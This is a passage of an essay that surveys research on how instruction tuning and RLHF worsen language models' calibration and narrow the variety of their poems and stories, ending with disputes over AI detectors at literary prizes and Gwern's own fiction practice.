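Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the base models' calibration to their training objective, cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual text. Suppose a model assigns 70% probability to its preferred answer on questions where that answer is right 60% of the time, and 30% to the only alternative. Its average loss is −0.6 × ln 0.7 − 0.4 × ln 0.3, or about 0.696. Lowering its confidence to 60% reduces the loss to 0.673. Training should find such an easy improvement, provided the model can tell in advance how its answers will be distributed.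 They proved that a model is calibrated exactly when no improvement of this kind remains, but did not fully prove that training finds them all.

A reward for correct answers has the opposite effect. With the same two answers, a model that picks the likelier one 60% of the time earns an average reward of 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, while a model that always picks it earns 0.60. Without a penalty for moving away from the starting model, the best policy is to give the likelier answer 100% probability, even though it is wrong 40% of the time.

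This explanation, based on the training objective, accounts for overconfidence without Gwern's single opinionated writer. Supervised fine-tuning helps to separate the two accounts because it teaches the model one assistant's voice but keeps the cross-entropy objective. If the single voice were the main problem, supervised fine-tuning should already make calibration much worse. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one further trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model. The DPO version was badly calibrated, while the supervised version was closer to the base model. This favours the explanation based on the training objective, but the comparison covers only one family of models.

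Base models can be miscalibrated too. When they wrote out their reasoning before answering mathematics questions, they became underconfident, probably because they could not predict their final answers. On school mathematics, their most common answer was nearly always right, but it often made up only a modest share of the 50 answers.

### Is RLHF to blame?

Tuning also worsens calibration in newer models. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, gave 22,267 factual questions to five pairs of base and tuned models. Expected calibration error rose in every pair, most steeply in Mistral-Nemo-12B, from 0.017 to 0.264. Each base model made between 38 and 104 errors with at least 95% confidence, while each tuned model made between 560 and 2,061. When the researchers drew ten more answers to the questions that the tuned models had confidently got wrong, 68.4% of the errors came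 back unchanged. This matches Gwern's complaint about repeated attempts.

These figures probably overstate the harm. The tuned models were also about 8 to 11 percentage points less accurate, which can raise the ECE even if confidence stays the same. Confidence here means the average probability per token (a geometric mean), so padding an answer with predictable words inflates it. If a model gives "Paris" 60% but ends a sentence with it after five other tokens at 99% each, its measured confidence is 91%.

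The researchers also gave three tuned models the same plain prompts as their base models, to separate the effect of the chat format from the effect of the model itself. The table shows the number of errors made with at least 95% confidence.

| Model | Base, plain prompt | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 864 | 1,630 |
| LLaMA-3-8B | 18 | 108 | 637 |
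| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 378 | 924 |

In Huang and colleagues' counts, only about half of the increase remains for Mistral, a third for Qwen and 15% for LLaMA when plain prompts replace the chat format. These counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the model account for most of the increase. Still, even with plain prompts, the tuned models make at least four times as many confident errors as the base models. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites a possible reason why the format matters: tuned models are more confident in an answer that the conversation presents as their own than in the same answer from a user.

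Huang and colleagues also followed one LLaMA model through its stages of tuning. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the entropy of the model's first token. DPO and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers then made the model extremely confident in more of its errors. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) finds that supervised fine-tuning can also significantly worsen calibration, particularly when the test questions differ from the training examples.

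In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning repaired calibration. In *Know When You're Wrong*, Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) started with a tuned Qwen3-4B model with an ECE of 0.163 and trained copies of it in three ways on the same data. Supervised fine-tuning reduced the ECE to 0.034, DPO to 0.117 and reinforcement learning to 0.135. The training data covered the same seven tasks as the test, which may be why supervised fine-tuning did so well. Xie and colleagues blame reinforcement learning for the original miscalibration, but neither it nor DPO raised the ECE in their experiment.

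Calibration loss therefore comes from tuning in general, and where researchers have separated the stages, training on preferences or rewards usually does more harm than supervised fine-tuning. Researchers have tied one kind of overconfidence to RLHF itself. Models state higher confidence in their answers after RLHF than before it, and reward models give higher scores to answers that state high confidence, whatever their quality. The evidence on the probabilities that models assign to their answers is less specific to RLHF. The stage-by-stage comparisons used DPO and automatic checks rather than a reward model trained on human ratings, and OpenAI's GPT-4 comparison doesn't separate RLHF from the rest of the tuning. Most published pairs of models have this last problem. *Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) compares the forecasts of base and tuned Llama models but doesn't attribute its results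 to RLHF, since Meta has not released the versions in between.

### Repairing the numbers

Researchers began trying to repair calibration soon after the problem appeared. In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic found that raising the temperature largely restored an RLHF model's calibration on multiple-choice questions. *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites the same paper as early evidence of the damage. In 2023, Tian and colleagues asked tuned models to state their confidence in words or numbers, and found that these statements were often better calibrated than the models' token probabilities.

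Stated confidence can still be poorly calibrated. *Assessing and Mitigating Miscalibration in LLM-Based Social Science Measurement* (2026) reports an expected calibration error of 0.329 for GPT-5-mini's stated confidence when it judged the humour of edited headlines. Temperature scaling, which fits a single number to labelled examples, reduced the error to 0.136. Platt scaling, which fits a slope and a shift, reduced it to 0.031.

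But confidence can have a low ECE and still be of little use. After Platt scaling, the Brier score (the average squared difference between confidence and outcome) was still 0.235, only slightly better than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The corrected confidence was right on average but gave little help in finding the wrong judgments. Platt scaling also changes only the number attached to an answer, so it won't stop a model from repeating itself.

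## Experiments and reader judgments on creative writing

Because confidence scores cannot show whether a model keeps writing the same story, researchers give a base model and its tuned versions the same creative task and compare what they write.

### Original poems and pleasant ones

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) compared Llama 3.1 with four tuned versions. Meta, which makes Llama, had tuned one. The other three came from an open recipe called Tulu. One had only supervised fine-tuning, one also had DPO, and one added reinforcement learning.

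West and Potts first asked each model for a random whole number from 0 to 10, and collected 1,500 answers. The tuned models strongly favoured 7, and most of them deviated from an even spread at least ten times as much as the base model. Of the tuned models, the one with only supervised fine-tuning deviated least. The base model also chose 7 most often, but by a much smaller margin, so tuning exaggerated an existing preference, much as Paul Christiano had suggested. When asked for ten numbers in one reply, the tuned models spread them far more evenly, though they repeated numbers less often than would happen by chance.

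West and Potts had the models play rock paper scissors against a program that could see their probabilities and always chose the best reply, so more predictable models lost more often. Among the versions with 70 billion parameters, the base model lost 15 more games in every hundred than it won. The gap was 21 games for the supervised version and 50 for Meta's tuned model.

The large base model, Meta's tuned version and the full Tulu version each wrote five four-line poems on each of four topics. Crowdworkers compared the poems in pairs. Some picked the more original poem, some the more pleasant, and some the one they preferred. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four topics, the most pleasant on none, and the most preferred on one. Its coffee poem is about adenosine and receptors, while one of Tulu's calls coffee "a soothing friend". Preference rose with pleasantness (a rank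 correlation of 0.34) and had almost no relation to originality (−0.08).

This supports Gwern's claim that ordinary raters prefer the tamer poems, which gives a reason why training on their preferences would reduce originality. But there were only 60 poems, and choosing a winner from each topic favors a model whose poems vary widely in quality. In contests of 15 poems, the base model's median rank for preference was 10.5.

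### Which stage narrows a story

In *Narrative Flattening*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026) followed OLMo 32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, through its tuning. They cut off human stories partway and had four versions of the model continue each one five times. Most of the stories came from *The New Yorker*, and the rest from writing workshops and a self-publishing site. The table gives the results for *The New Yorker*. Topic unevenness is high when a story lingers on one subject and then jumps to another.

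| Writer | Topic unevenness | Variation in style across stories (human = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Human authors | 0.105 | 1.00 |
| Base model | 0.096 | 6.03 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 0.089 | 0.84 |
| After DPO | 0.081 | 0.49 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.081 | 0.52 |

Supervised fine-tuning accounts for most of the fall in stylistic variation, DPO for most of the rest, and reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers for almost none. The estimate for supervised fine-tuning is the least certain, because the base model received only the story, while the tuned models received it in a chat format with an instruction.

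Gwern complained about getting the same attempt repeatedly from one prompt, and the training stages rank differently on that kind of repetition. Among the five continuations of a single opening, stylistic variation fell to 83% of the base model's level after supervised fine-tuning and to about 40% after DPO. The human stories from the three collections differ plainly in style, but the final model's continuations of them were nearly indistinguishable by the same measure.

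In some respects, the base model was no closer to human authors than the final model was. Its style varied six times as much as a human author's, and a classifier labelled 47% of its sentences as conflict, compared with 20% for the human authors and 7.5% for the final model. Li and colleagues write that tuning left the model further from human writers on such measures than before, but by their figures the gap on conflict narrowed from 27 points to about 12. They make no claim about which continuations are better.

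*Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) showed that the order of damage is not fixed, using Olmo 3 7B, a smaller model of the same family. Olmo 3 7B has three tuned lines. Think was trained on worked reasoning from two other models. Instruct continued from Think's supervised stage with examples from a wider range of sources. RL-Zero skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO. The table gives the change in variety of meaning at each stage, averaged over 15 tasks, as a percentage of the base model's variety.

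| Line | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | none | none | −7 | 93% |

RL-Zero was trained without a reward for creative writing, and its stories stayed about as varied as the base model's. Reinforcement learning therefore does not narrow a model under every kind of reward.

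When Karouzos and colleagues sampled 16 stories per prompt, the base model produced the equivalent of 6.9 distinct stories and the Think and Instruct models about 2.6. Yet the Think model's wording became more varied as its stories converged. Gwern had predicted this pattern in the dispute with Conjecture, arguing that a model's wording could vary freely while its stories still always reached the same ending.

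An AI judge, GPT-4.1-mini, preferred the tuned models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. RL-Zero, which had kept its variety, won only about half its comparisons. The judge is also a tuned model and may share the tuned models' taste, but shared taste alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin. At this size, tuning seems to have improved the typical story while reducing variety across stories.

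### Do raters cause the narrowing?

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, tested the part of Gwern's argument in which he blames the raters. They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a public set of human ratings in which raters had marked both answers as equally correct. The answer that was more probable under a base model had a clear advantage in helpfulness ratings, which it should not have had if raters cared only about substance. The estimated weight on typical wording, α, was 0.57 when measured with one base model and 0.65 with another.

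In the formula for RLHF, such a bias has the same effect as a lower temperature. If the reward is an answer's true quality plus α times the logarithm of its base probability, the exact solution becomes:

tuned probability ∝ (base probability)^(1 + α/β) × exp(true quality / β)

Suppose two jokes are equally good and the base model produces one three times as often as the other. An unbiased reward model would leave those odds at 3 to 1. With α at 0.5 and β at 0.25, the exponent is 3 and the odds become 27 to 1, so the more common joke's share rises from 75% to 96%. (The measured α can't be used directly in the formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from the average probability per token.) Bias in the ratings explains why equally good answers would not keep their original proportions, which Gwern's verbal argument did not explain. It also provides a cause for the sharpening that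 Christiano described.

The evidence that raters are biased toward familiar wording is a correlation, and some of their preference may not be bias, since familiar wording can make an answer easier to use. Zhang and colleagues' own test of poems by Tulu 70B poses a bigger difficulty. The base model scored 45.4% for variety, the supervised model 20.8% and the DPO model 10.8%. About seven-tenths of the loss therefore came during supervised training, before the model had trained on any preferences. Raters could have caused that part only indirectly, if the example answers came from models that earlier ratings had already made less varied.

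Sharpening also does not easily explain why language models write so often about a lighthouse keeper named Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026), in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?*, asked four models from different developers for a story 5,000 times each, with no further instructions. At least one of eleven words, including "Elias", "Mara", "keeper" and "lighthouse", appeared in 88.3% of the stories. Over half had a lighthouse. "Elias" was about 900 times as frequent in the stories as in contemporary novels, and it was rare in the web text used to train OLMo 3.

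A preference for typical text should not favour a name that is rare in the training text, unless the base model already tends to pick that name when asked for a story. Hamilton and Mimno did not sample the base model to check whether it does. They searched OLMo's tuning data and found the eleven words in 3.0% of the stories used for supervised fine-tuning, 8.0% of those used for DPO and 10.9% of those used for reinforcement learning. This suggests that the later stages play a part, but for DPO they counted only the preferred story in each pair, so the figures can't show that anyone preferred a story because it contained these words. A GPT model, rather than a person, also made the choice in some of the Instruct line's preference pairs.

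### Hidden, lost or relearned

Zhang and colleagues then tried to recover the variety with a prompt. In their method, verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for five answers and the probability of each. The prompt tells the model to draw the answers at random, either from the whole range of possible answers or only from the unlikely ones. When asked in the ordinary way for a story beginning "Without a goodbye", a model wrote three times about a woman called Elara who vanishes and leaves a man called Liam. With the new prompt, it wrote about an email from a friend who is moving to Patagonia, the death of the last star, and a DJ who collapses mid-song.

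Across several models, the method made creative writing 1.6 to 2.1 times as varied as usual. On the Tulu poems, it kept 66.8% of the base model's variety after DPO, while a direct request kept 23.8%. Human raters' scores for variety, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose from 1.83 to 3.01 for jokes and from 2.74 to 3.06 for stories.

The stated probabilities may matter less than the request for several answers. Just asking for five jokes, without probabilities, scored 2.93. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) reports that on questions with many valid answers, verbalized sampling did about as well as a plain request for all the answers at once, or worse. When a model writes five stories in one reply, the first four are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them in the fifth, just as the tuned Llama models avoided repeating numbers within one reply.

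Still, a prompt doesn't change the model itself, so any variety it brings out must have survived tuning. Gwern was therefore right that much of the lost variety is hidden. Karouzos and colleagues, however, concluded that no change made while the model generates text could cure the collapse by itself. But the change they tested was switching off the model's written reasoning, which is much weaker evidence than a failed attempt to ask for variety would be. Neither experiment shows that a prompt can bring back literary skill.

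Recovery by further training is harder to interpret, because the new examples may reteach an ability the model had lost rather than uncover one it still had. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, gave four tuned models supervised training on people's answers to social surveys. Before this training, three of the four were between 1.6 and 2.9 times as likely as people to give the same answer twice. With enough examples, all four came close to the human level. Results were similar for computer programs, where some models had started out more varied than people, but the paper did not test fiction. The experiment rules out permanent damage to variety, at least on these tasks.

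### Judging one text and judging many

*Echoes in AI* (2025) describes how one output may seem fresh, but reading many from the same prompt is deflating. In 100 GPT-4 continuations of a short piece by Kafka, bakeries kept turning up. Someone who reads only one story can't notice this repetition, so high ratings for single texts aren't evidence against mode collapse.

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) counts against the idea that tuned models must write badly. Writers from leading American creative writing programmes competed with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of celebrated authors. In a second round, the AI passages came from versions of ChatGPT that the researchers had each trained further on one author's complete works. The judges, 28 readers trained in creative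 writing and 516 general readers with college education, did not know who had written each passage.

The table gives the share of comparisons that the AI passage won. The figures for prompted models are conversions of the published odds ratios.

| Readers and question | Prompted AI | AI trained on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, quality of writing | 27% | 58% |
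| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality of writing | 57% | 70% |

In the first column, people who know writing disliked the chatbot's prose and the wider public slightly preferred it, much as Gwern described. The second column fits Gwern's account less well, because the model that beat trained writers was a tuned one. A company's ordinary fine-tuning service was enough to make it, at a median cost of $81 per author, so nobody had to release a base model.

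The result is limited because the human competitors were imitating someone else's style, which may not show them at their best, and because a 450-word passage needs no plot. Chakrabarty and colleagues also did not measure whether a model trained on one novelist keeps writing the same scene.

Longer stories from newer chatbots look alike. *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026) worked backwards from 10,272 published short stories to prompts that might have produced them, then gave the prompts to five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An AI model coded every story for plot, time, character and similar features. Using those features and ignoring style, a classifier separated human from AI stories with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, of 93.2%. The AI stories explained their themes too much and kept to tidy single plots, while the human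 stories jumped around in time more and left their characters' choices more morally ambiguous.

The five models' stories also resembled one another, while the human stories varied more. Part of that difference is expected when comparing a few models with thousands of authors. Li and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing a tuned model's continuations with its base model's continuations of the same opening, and still found that the tuned model's varied less. *StoryScope* includes no base models, so it can't show that tuning made the stories alike.

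### Prize juries and AI detectors

In 2026 many people believed that an AI-written story had won a literary prize, which might seem a better test of quality than a survey. Readers and judges for the Commonwealth Short Story Prize cut 7,806 entries to five regional winners, whose stories appeared in the magazine *Granta* (The Free Press, 2026). On 18 May, the business professor Ethan Mollick posted that the Caribbean winner, "The Serpent in the Grove" by Jamir Nazir, looked entirely AI-generated (Global Voices, *The serpent in the code*, 2026). *Granta* had no part in choosing the winners. Rausing (2026) said in *Rausing Statement* that the magazine had asked Claude about the story, and that Claude had answered that a human had almost certainly not written it unaided, but Rausing ended the statement on a note of caution.

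The Commonwealth Foundation examined drafts, notes and timestamped documents and concluded that none of the regional winners had used AI to create their stories. Nazir then won the overall prize, as Scroll.in's *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize* (2026) reports. *Granta* ended its partnership with the prize, according to Repeating Islands' *Jamir Nazir wins 2026 Commonwealth Short Story Prize following AI review* (2026).

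The Caine Prize for African Writing faced a similar dispute that autumn, after the detection program Pangram marked nearly all of Simbarashe Kundizeza's winning story as AI-generated. *Caine Prize clears Zimbabwean author of AI writing allegations* (Mutsaka, 2026) reports that the organisers interviewed Kundizeza, analysed the metadata of his drafts and let the award stand. *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (Bartlett, 2026) describes the questions the case raised about racial bias and the reliability of detectors.

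Neither prize is evidence that a tuned model can win over a literary jury. Detectors can't settle such cases either. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment, the detector Pangram flagged none of the human passages and 97% of those from prompted models, but only 3% of those from models trained on an author's work.

### Gwern's practice since 2025

By 2025 Gwern was using language models for fiction and thought the results had improved. In *Towards Better LLM Creative Writing*, Gwern (2025) lists several pieces, including "October The First Is Too Late" and "Parliament of Rag & Bone", as tests of a prompt that makes a model generate many ideas, rank them and select the best. Gwern wrote that the models "finally seem at the point where you can curate good stuff out of them".

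That praise is for a model working with an editor. Gwern had also selected the GPT-3 samples of 2020, but the newer methods work against a chatbot's habits. In one, Gwern asks the model to suggest edits, expecting them to make the text sound like ChatGPT, and then gives them back to the model as examples of what to avoid. Gwern found that suggestions for a very short story improved when the model had to work out why its earlier ones were bad. Gwern thought this kind of intensive search and personalisation seemed critical for getting from mediocre output to good writing.

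So Gwern no longer treated tuning as a complete barrier to good fiction, although he does not return to the forecast in the essay. In the last line, he still fears a future in which superhuman programming arrives and all the art is "RLHF'd AI slop".

Outsiders can't test whether the base models behind the leading chatbots write better still, because the companies do not release them. The few people who had access to GPT-4-base have shared only impressions, such as the user who found its lines too poetic to resist. The controlled comparisons of poems and stories used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. In the only comparison where whole stories were judged for quality, the base model lost nearly every time, but it was the smallest of these models, and no editor had picked out its best work.
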